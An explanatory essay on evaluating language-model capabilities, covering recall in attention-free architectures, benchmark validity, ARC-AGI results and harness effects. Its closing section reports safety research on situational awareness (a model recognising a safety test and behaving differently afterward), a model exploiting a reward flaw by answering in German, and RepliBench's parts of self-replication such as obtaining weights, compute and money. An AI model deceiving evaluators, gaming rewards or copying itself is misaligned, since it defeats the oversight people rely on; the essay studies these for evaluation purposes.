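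### A case in full: recall without attention

One project went from finding a failure to building a targeted test to making a repair. It concerned attention, the mechanism most language models use to compare each token with earlier ones and determine which matter for the next prediction. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts require a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore built models without attention that need less computation, and by 2023 some of these seemed to match models with attention.

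In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training 17 models with and without attention, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on text from the same collection. Most of the models without attention were gated convolutions. A convolution mixes each token with earlier ones, using weights that depend on how far back they are. It learns these weights in training and then applies the same weights to every text. Gating multiplies the result, number by number, by another transformed copy of the input.

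The surface task was predicting the next token, and the measure was perplexity, φ:

$$\log \varphi = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

T is the set of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Even the best attention-free models had higher perplexity than those with attention, by 2.14 points at 70 million parameters, 0.59 at about 160 million and 0.35 at about 360 million.

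#### Locating the gap

Arora and colleagues noticed that the attention-free models had trouble repeating something from earlier in the text. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later has the word "Tim", a model that can look back should predict "Rice". To measure this, they picked out every token that completed a pair already seen in the same text, leaving out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in training, since a model could simply have memorised those. These recall tokens, R, made up 6.4% of the text. Their share of the gap is

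$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta \log \varphi_R \cdot |R|}{\Delta \log \varphi \cdot |T|}$$

where Δ is the difference between an attention-free model and one with attention. For Hyena, a gated convolution, with 158 million parameters, the difference was 0.84 on recall tokens and about 0.05 overall. Since 0.84 × 0.064 is also about 0.05, recall accounts for the whole gap.

On average, Arora and colleagues attribute 82% of the gap to recall, but that figure is approximate. For example, they list 98% for a larger Hyena model, but applying the same formula to its published perplexities gives only about two-thirds. The weakness in recall is still clear, since a 70-million-parameter model with attention beat a Hyena model 20 times its size on recall tokens, with a perplexity of 2.41 against 3.43.

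#### The test that missed it

This was surprising because researchers already had a test of recall, and gated convolutions passed it. The model read a list of letters and numbers, such as A 4 B 3 C 6, and then a single letter. If the letter was B, the answer was 3.

Arora and colleagues found three differences between this test and real text. The test had only one query, while a passage of ordinary text may require many recalls. The query always came at the end. The test also used fewer than 50 different symbols, which is less than the model's width (the number of values the model uses to represent each token). Real vocabularies are much larger than the model's width.

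The new test, multi-query associative recall, has many queries at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. After A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the model might have to give the numbers paired with A, C, F, E and B in turn. Among small two-layer models trained on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, those with attention answered perfectly at every length with a width of only 64. Those with gated convolutions did not get above 90% unless their width was at least the sequence length.

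In *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang separately ran a similar test on two finished models with about seven billion parameters each. As the number of pairs to recall rose from 16 to 256, the attention-free RWKV got steadily worse, while Llama 2, which has attention, did not. The models were trained on different data, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

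#### Why width matters

In the sequence C 8 A 3 A 3 C 8, the model has to predict the last 3 and the last 8. The second A is two places after the first, and the second C is six places after the first. A model with attention compares the second C with every earlier token, finds the first C and copies what followed it. The distance doesn't matter, and each token's representation only needs to store two symbols, the token itself and its neighbour.

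A single convolution can't do this because it looks back the same distance from every token. If that distance is two, it finds the match for A but not for C. The model can get around this by using different parts of its width for different distances. It brings every earlier token forward to the current position, then uses gating to pick out the match. A sequence of n tokens has up to n possible distances, so the required width grows in proportion to n. As Eyuboglu and colleagues explain, a convolution has to move everything before it can compare tokens, unlike attention, which compares them first.

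The old test therefore measured whether an architecture could recall at all, when what mattered was how much width it needed. The argument applies to models with few layers. Arora and colleagues also prove that a convolution model with more layers can solve the new test without such a large width. The number of layers it needs grows slowly as the text gets longer.

#### The repair

If the models lacked recall, giving them a way to look back should improve their predictions on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues took a simplified gated convolution and added three layers of attention that worked only at tokens which had already occurred in the text. As a control, they put the same amount of attention at random positions. The table shows perplexities for the smaller models, which had 125 to 168 million parameters:

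| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| No attention | 12.90 | 8.68 | 13.29 |
| Attention at random positions | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.83 |
| Attention at repeated tokens | 11.06 | 2.70 | 12.19 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed 97.4% of the overall gap (1.84 of 1.89 points), while attention placed at random closed about 41%. With about 360 million parameters, the targeted version closed 94%, but the random version did worse than the model with no attention. That result may reflect a problem in training, so the smaller models probably give the fairer comparison.

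The repair also lowered perplexity on the other tokens, to below that of the model with attention throughout. Those tokens make up 93.6% of the text, and by the formula above they account for about half of the total improvement. One reason may be that the added attention was applied at every repeated token, including common words. Another possible reason is that models also need to recall things that recur in different words, which a count of exact pairs misses. The experiment is good evidence that these models needed a way to look back at particular earlier tokens, but weaker evidence that recalling exact pairs was all they lacked.

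Eyuboglu and colleagues later proposed an architecture called Based, which generalises these prototypes. *Physics of Language Models* found that models with no attention still had trouble with recall in 2026.

### Repair through training

Developers more often repair a model by changing its training. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, by a team at Baidu, describes two such repairs. In one of them, the model turned out to have the capability it was suspected of lacking.

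The team continued training a language model on 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.3% to 25.1% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The drop could have meant that the model had become worse at reasoning. The team then looked at the 5,545 questions that have a fixed set of possible answers. On these, accuracy is the share of responses that begin with the right answer, multiplied by the share of those responses that the marking program accepts.

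| Model | Begins with the right answer | Accepted when it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 50.4% | 99.8% | 50.3% |
| After the extra training | 69.3% | 37.3% | 25.9% |
| After the repair | 69.3% | 99.7% | 69.1% |

The model was giving the right answer more often, but then it kept writing, often starting what looked like a new web page. The training program had not scored the model's predictions of the marker that ends each document, so the model was not trained to stop. When the team repeated the training and changed only the treatment of that marker, the BBH score rose to 66.4%.

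This repair is unusually clean because the share of correct answers stayed the same while the share of accepted answers recovered. Eleven of the other 15 benchmarks moved by less than a point. An evaluator who responded to the BBH score by building a reasoning test would have been looking for a decline in reasoning that hadn't happened.

The other repair concerned a real weakness in mathematics. Even with 128 attempts at each problem, a starting model solved only 6.67% of the AIME problems from 2025 and none from 2026. To find out why, the team labelled 9,304 easier problems with the operations they require. The model solved 74% of the problems that needed only arithmetic, 49% of all problems that involved arithmetic, and about 24% of those that also required keeping track of several conditions. The team concluded that the main difficulty was combining operations.

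The team then ranked combinations of up to three operations. A combination ranked higher if its error rate was above average, if adding one operation made another much less reliable, or if the model did worse on three operations together than its results on the pairs would predict. Combinations that appeared in few problems counted for less because their error rates were uncertain. The team picked training examples that used the highest-ranked combinations, while keeping the training method and the amount of instruction data fixed. The new model solved 26.67% of the problems from each year within 128 attempts. If each year had the usual 30 problems, that is eight a year, up from two in one year and none in the other. The model's general performance hardly changed.

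The improvement over the starting model could come from choosing the right examples, from more training in mathematics, or from both. To tell these effects apart, a developer can train another copy of the starting model on the same number of mathematics examples, chosen without the diagnosis, much as Zeng and colleagues did with EvalTree.

### What validity requires

Philosophers of measurement disagree about which evidence makes a test valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Timo Freiesleben defends an account that the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. On their view, a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations to other capabilities and to particular tasks, so researchers should write down that network before they build a test.

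Freiesleben takes his example from a leading theory of human abilities, which links reasoning to working memory. He also treats reasoning as unrelated to emotional intelligence in his version of the network. The researcher builds tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism, and combines the results into a reasoning score. She then checks whether scores across many models show the relations in the network. Agreement, separation and prediction are all checks of this kind.

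Suppose a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The tests may be poor, or a theory of human abilities may not fit language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually doubt the tests first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. This seems sensible for now, but if researchers keep adjusting their tests until the results match human psychology, they will never find out where models differ from people. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may also need to change.

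Messick and Kane developed a different, argument-based account in which validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. The evaluator states each claim that leads from the score to a decision and gives evidence for it. In a 2025 paper on benchmarks, Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka applied this approach to narrower targets such as weather forecasting.

For the ledgers, the evidence needed would depend on the company's decision. If the company is deciding whether to pay for training data about tracking, it needs evidence that better tracking leads to better totals, so repair matters most. If it is choosing between two models, it only needs the cup test to predict which will make fewer mistakes, whatever the test measures. The evidence can also go out of date, as it did for the Winograd schemas, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

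Freiesleben objects that the argument-based account gives little help in working out what a broad term like "reasoning" means. The objection is weaker when an evaluator has inferred a capability from particular failures, because she has already specified what the model can't do and which results would count against her explanation. In that case, the argument-based account seems the more useful guide to which checks to run. Freiesleben acknowledges that the two accounts can also be combined, using the network to establish what the term means and the argument to justify acting on a score.

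Both accounts avoid Borsboom's strict causal requirement that the capability exist inside the model. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show that it does, since researchers who study the inner workings of language models have mostly explained narrow behaviours. He also quotes Borsboom's complaint that correlations are never enough, and replies that real causes would at least produce the expected correlations. Repairing a model gives stronger evidence than a correlation, though it doesn't settle what exists inside the model. When Arora and colleagues changed how a model could use earlier text, its predictions changed too, in a way that depended on where they put the attention.

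### When a finite set of tests is enough

Every check uses a limited number of tasks, but a claim about a capability also covers untried tasks. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) shows when such a claim can follow from the results, which depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

Averages are manageable. Suppose the company has m clients with different mixtures of ledgers and wants to know the model's error rate for each client. If the clients' ledgers have nothing in common, it has to test each client separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to m. If they overlap, it can draw tests from one shared pool, q, and reweight the results. When half of the pool is long ledgers but 80% of a client's ledgers are long, each result on a long ledger counts 1.6 times for that client and each result on a short one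 counts 0.4 times. To estimate every client's error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that any estimate is further off, the number of tests needed is on the order of

$$n \approx \frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad V = \min_q \max_i \sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)} - 1\right)^2$$

Here p_i(z) is how often ledger z occurs for client i, and V measures how badly the best possible pool fits the client it fits worst. For the client with 80% long ledgers, the sum is 0.36. For a client whose only kind of ledger makes up 1% of the pool, it is 99, because that client's estimate depends on only a few of the results. With 100 clients and a V of 1, the shared pool needs about one-fiftieth as many tests as testing each client separately, ignoring constant factors.

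Claims about every case are much harder to support. Suppose that someone wants to establish that a model can add any two six-digit numbers. There are about a trillion pairs. If the model gets 1,000 of them wrong, and they lie together at some unknown point, the chance that a million tests include even one of them is at most

$$\frac{10^6 \times 10^3}{10^{12}} = 0.001$$

Using earlier results to choose each new test doesn't help, because until a test finds an error, every answer is correct whether or not errors exist. Wu and colleagues prove that this problem arises even for quite simple programs, since two comparisons are enough to make a program go wrong within one range of inputs. Their proof covers the worst case, but models like those in the execution study make errors in more predictable places, such as on long sequences. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for the networks behind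 language models but have not proved them.

The solution is to know something about how the system works. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions give different outputs on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, the chance that a wrong one passes 20 random tests is about one in a million.

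Nobody has knowledge that exact about a language model, but an explanation of a failure can still support some predictions about untested cases. The width argument gives an evaluator reason to expect that a two-layer convolution model with a width of 128 will fail the recall test at 512 tokens, even if it has passed at 64. Without such an explanation, she can still make claims about averages. If a model correctly totals all 299 ledgers in a random sample, she can say with 95% confidence that it gets at least 99% of ledgers of that kind right, but not that it gets every one right.

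## What to conclude when models pass the test

Suppose a new model passes the cup test, which an older model failed. It may now be able to keep a value up to date, but other explanations fit. It may have found a shortcut. Its training data may have included the test's questions, or thousands of similar ones. Or the harness may have tracked the cups for the model, for example by updating a list of them after every swap.

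To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator generates new cup puzzles, writes a version about parcels moving between lorries, runs the original test in a plain harness without tools, and goes back to the ledgers.

| Explanation | New cup puzzles | Parcels | Plain harness | Ledgers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gained the capability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fewer errors, if poor tracking caused them |
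| Found a shortcut in the cup puzzles | Passes | Fails | Passes | No change |
| Memorised the questions | Fails | Fails | Passes | No change |
| Trained on many similar puzzles | Passes | Fails | Passes | No change |
| Relied on the harness | Passes | Passes only if the harness can track parcels | Fails | Fewer errors only in that harness |

A model that uses a shortcut and a model trained on similar puzzles would get the same results. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by removing the suspected shortcut but keeping the cups. If the model still passes, it wasn't using that shortcut.

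She also needs enough new puzzles to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose the model gets 95 of 100 old puzzles right and 80 of 100 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for it, a gap that large would appear by chance well under 1% of the time. With 20 puzzles in each set, and scores of 19 and 16, it would appear about a third of the time. The new puzzles may also be harder. She can check this by giving both sets to people or to a model that predates the test.

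### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense built from pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which noun is meant, and the designers tried to avoid words that occur more often with one noun than with the other. To choose correctly, a reader seemed to need to know how one object fits inside another.

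Early programs did little better than guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019, language models trained on huge amounts of text, and then on similar puzzles, scored above 90%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) reviewed this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* and concluded that the systems had beaten the test without acquiring the commonsense reasoning it was meant to require.

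Results on new puzzles had already given reason for doubt. Sakaguchi and colleagues gathered about 44,000 pronoun puzzles for a collection called WinoGrande and filtered out many that a program could answer from word associations. A model that scored 90% on Levesque's puzzles scored 79% on the remaining ones, while people scored 94%. Some of the drop occurred because the filter removed puzzles that were easy for this kind of model. But the result fits the view that the model had partly relied on associations that the designers of Levesque's puzzles thought they had excluded. The designers wrongly assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve the puzzles because people use it to solve them.

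### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a series of tests to avoid this problem. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and the knowledge it started with. A test of intelligence should therefore consist of tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

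Computers had by then beaten the best human players at Go, and Chollet wanted a test where memorised patterns would not help. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that children have by about age four, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. People wrote the puzzles by hand, giving each a different rule. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that online workers averaged 77% on a public set.

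The best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, although developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold over that period. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing. The test had apparently detected a change that making models larger had not produced on its own.

The test also had a serious weakness. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entries in the 2020 competition together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force. The programs tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fitted the examples.

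ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes brute force harder. Its puzzles are meant to require four things of the solver:

- applying several rules that affect each other;
- carrying out steps that each depend on the result of the one before;
- changing how a rule applies according to context;
- using symbols whose meaning the puzzle itself defines.

The designers wrote more puzzles than they needed and tested them on 407 members of the public. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it. If a single program could probably solve two puzzles, they removed one of them. On average, 75% of the people who tried a puzzle solved it. The designers also matched the public and private sets so that average human accuracy on them was within one percentage point, which makes it easier to interpret a gap between a model's scores on the two sets.

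In May 2025, o3 at its medium setting scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on the second version, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

#### Signs of training on the format

Part of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. The test gives models each grid as a table of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses. The model had evidently seen ARC data in training, although Chollet and colleagues can't say how much this helped or whether anyone intended it.

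Developers can prepare a model for a test even when its puzzles are kept private. They can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same format, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, few of the private ones would be very different from those used in training.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI 1 but about 17% of those in ARC-AGI 2. A model can therefore score high on ARC-AGI 1 without being able to do anything else. Large models may not have succeeded in the same way, but their scores alone can't rule it out.

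Harnesses also account for some of the progress. A company called Poetiq wrote one that makes Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. With this harness, the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

### ARC-AGI-3

By 2026, reasoning models could often infer a rule from examples that someone had chosen for them. In real situations an agent usually has to find its own examples and work out what is worth doing. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, names four abilities that its third version is meant to require:

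- exploration, or acting in order to get information;
- modelling, or turning observations into a working account of how the environment behaves;
- goal-setting, or deciding what to aim for without instructions;
- planning and execution, which includes changing course when something unexpected happens.

The test consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

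The foundation set up a small game studio to make the games. The developers avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and tried not to copy existing games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The 110 private games are deliberately harder than the 25 public ones and use mostly different mechanics.

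Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it is little evidence of how well a typical person does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

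The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a representative human tester needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for models that are faster than people. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that never finishes gets zero. Later levels count for more, so finishing only the first of five levels earns at most one-fifteenth of the credit for a game.

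When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games used for commercial models. A model that completed only the first level of four games, at human speed, would have scored about the same.

#### What the harness changed

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its moves and the short notes it had written beside them. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

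OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. The new settings probably removed an obstacle rather than supplying the abilities being tested, because they contain no information about the games and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. If so, some of the failures in the official harness were not evidence that the model lacked the ability to explore or plan.

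ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives results for both kinds of harness. In the standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The provider's harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
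| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The bottom row suggests that keeping private reasoning doesn't fully explain the improvement. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have little or no private reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may account for most of that increase, but ARC Prize changed both features together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. An evaluator could separate their effects by running the model with neither feature, with each one alone and with both.

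ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should pass in the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. For a claim about the four abilities, though, the higher score seems the better evidence, because the standard harness also requires careful note-taking, which isn't on the foundation's list. People in the study had no scratch pad, but they could still remember what they had thought on earlier moves.

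Other harnesses do contribute to the abilities being tested. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a more general system that has the model write a program simulating each game and directs it towards actions whose effects are uncertain. The paper reports that this system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.40% and finished 20 of the 25 public games. Without the part that tracks uncertainty, the score was about 20 points lower. A pass in this harness is good evidence of the combined system's abilities, but not of the model's ability to decide what to explore on its own.

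#### What Astra's score supports

Astra's result is stronger evidence of a gained capability than the high scores on earlier versions of the test, because the scored games are private and unlike the public ones, and the scoring penalises blind trial and error. At maximum effort in the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its notes contained its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves.

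This doesn't rule out practice on similar games. The foundation wants to discount systems that developers have prepared for the test, but it can't inspect the training of a commercial model. The 55 games also pass through the companies' servers whenever a model plays them, which creates a small risk of a leak. The other 55 private games could serve as new items, but running a commercial model on them would create the same risk. A test in a new format, such as learning unfamiliar office software without a manual, would help more. If Astra did well there too, practice on grid games would be a much less likely explanation.

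Repeating the surface task is harder with ARC, because ARC didn't begin with one. The company with the ledgers can check whether the totals have improved. But a claim about learning in general covers so many tasks that someone first has to choose a few to check, preferably before seeing how models do on them.

### Can search explain the scores?

Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 was not due to intelligence. They point out that a small set of known operations can express every rule in the puzzles, and that a solver can check a proposed rule against the examples before answering. A solver can therefore try combinations of operations until one fits, which they argue o3 did at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Most real problems don't allow this kind of trial and error. For example, someone who presses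 the wrong buttons on a coffee machine has already spoiled the drink.

With 50 operations, there are 125,000 ways to combine three in order, which a computer can try almost instantly, and about 16 billion ways to combine six. Blind search therefore needs much more computation for longer rules, like those in ARC-AGI-2. But the solver can still check its guesses, and a model that guesses well needs to try far fewer combinations.

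The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, where every trial uses up an action. Once a model has learned a game's rules, it can still search for a solution without taking actions. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs to find routes and predict guards' movements. But it first had to learn the rules by playing, which is much of what the test is meant to measure. Pfister and Jud's wider complaint still applies, because all the games share one narrow format. ARC Prize accepts that the games' fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

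### Moving the target

The foundation describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target" and says that each new version measures what remains of it. A critic can reply that no result could then count against the claim that a gap exists. Pfister and Jud recall that researchers thought chess, Go and translation required intelligence until machines succeeded at them.

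The charge is unfair to the individual versions. o3's fall from 53.0% to 3.0% was evidence that its success on the first version did not extend to longer rules in the same format. For the third version, the foundation defined success in advance as matching human efficiency on unseen private games, and by ARC Prize's measure Astra has done so. The foundation also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it didn't invent that reservation afterwards. ARC Prize also reports that it was wrong to expect models to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

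The charge is stronger against the general claim. Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a real condition, but nobody can observe that something is impossible, and designers who look long enough will probably find an exception. Suppose a model fails only 1% of the kinds of task that people find easy. A designer who tries 200 kinds at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one that it fails. To interpret that failure, we need to know how many kinds the designer tried.

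Drops in scores between versions of a test need the same caution. In their survey, Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three between the first two versions for every type of system, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. But the designers made the second version harder on purpose, so some drop was to be expected. The survey also lists Gemini 3 Deep Think at over 96% on the first version and 84.6% on the second, a much smaller drop, which makes "fundamental" look too strong.

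The foundation could answer the charge by publishing a few commitments before it releases another version:

1. The ability it believes models lack, and a task outside the benchmark that they should fail for the same reason.
2. The score, the harness and the kinds of preparation that would count as a pass.
3. How it chooses tasks, including how many it discarded because models could already do them.
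4. The claim it will withdraw if a model passes and also succeeds on the outside task.

To test the general claim, the foundation could ask independent designers for 100 new kinds of task, chosen only because people find them easy and not tried on any model first. If a model then passed all 100, we could apply the formula for runs of failures to this run of successes and estimate that the model fails fewer than about 3% of such tasks. The foundation could agree in advance that this result would close the gap for the sort of tasks those designers produce.

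ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Neither task would be easy for most people, so failing such a test would not show the kind of gap that Chollet's condition describes.

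## Testing components of a dangerous capability before the whole appears

Safety researchers often want to know about a capability that no model has yet shown, such as copying itself to other computers. They can list the parts that the capability would require, write a targeted test for each, and track which parts models still lack. If they test only the whole capability, they will see every model fail until one succeeds with little warning.

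### Situational awareness

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) took this approach to situational awareness in *Taken out of context*. They define a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise whether it is in training, testing or use, and knows that these facts apply to itself. To explain the last condition, they imagine that the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for any until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. A model with situational awareness could recognise a safety test, behave well during it and behave differently afterwards.

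The team believed that the language models of 2023 had very little situational awareness, so testing for it directly would have revealed little about when it might appear. They looked for an ability that situational awareness requires, but that was easier to measure and would improve gradually as models grew. For example, to recognise a safety test that isn't labelled as one, a model has to recall papers or code about the test from its training. The team called this out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the model uses facts from training that the prompt doesn't contain or obviously point to, without writing out its reasoning.

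To measure it, they invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. They trained GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of these habits but gave no examples of them. They then asked each model how Pangolin would answer a question written in English, and counted any answer in German as correct. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents.

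| Training | Prompt | Average accuracy over seven chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3) | Names the chatbot | 2% |
| One description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times (GPT-3) | Names the chatbot | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description (GPT-3) | Names the chatbot | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus examples from other chatbots (LLaMA-13B, the best model) | Names the company | 9% |

The team attributed the difference between 2% and 6% to errors in the automatic marking, so only the models trained on paraphrases clearly succeeded. Larger models did better. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, which suggests they had more trouble acting on a fact than remembering it. But the scores also depend on whether a model can do the tasks at all. For example, a model may work out that it should give a calling code but not know Zimbabwe's.

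Another experiment tested whether this ability could help a model exploit a flaw in its training. The team trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews. A program scored its answers, giving up to one point for a positive review and ten extra points for any answer in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not German. Models already trained on text about Pangolin's habit soon answered in German 88% of the time, while the others never discovered the extra points.

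Berglund and colleagues warn that even a perfect score on their chatbot tests would not show that a model had a dangerous form of situational awareness. The models already knew German, so the tests also did not show whether a model could learn an unfamiliar task from a description alone.

### Out-of-context reasoning in later models

In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson reversed the problem by showing models a chatbot's behaviour and asking for its name. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier answers appeared to be in German. It called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without those answers. It could not identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not identify any of them.

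In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested the harder skill of combining two facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, that a fictional man, Russ, is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could recall each fact perfectly. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but did well if they could write out the steps first.

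An evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that the models lacked this part. The team then taught Llama 3 8B only one invented fact for each question, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and asked who created that language. The model had learned more than 99% of the invented facts and already knew about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without written steps. It would have scored about 64% if it had combined every pair of facts it knew, so it could combine facts this way but often didn't. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial experiments can make a capability look absent when it isn't.

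Other researchers have found related abilities. According to the summary in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some models that had learned to prefer risky choices could describe themselves as risky without being told they were. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) reports that models can learn to carry out a procedure from a written description of it, given suitable training data. Evans (2026) acknowledges in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it.

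GPT-4o and Llama 3 are well behind the leading models of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models lack. Models have also shown one part of situational awareness, because they can sometimes tell testing from real use, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

That does not show that they rely on out-of-context reasoning. A model might notice clues in the prompt and work out in writing that it is being tested, which developers could catch by reading its reasoning. The chatbot tests are still useful because they track a kind of awareness that would leave no written trace.

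### Self-replication

In 2025 the Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations for the parts of self-replication. To copy itself without help, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), obtain a computer and the money to pay for it, install itself on the computer, and keep its access to it.

The Institute has reported results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks were simplified and run in controlled settings, and the Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had also seen no evidence that any model had tried to replicate on its own initiative.

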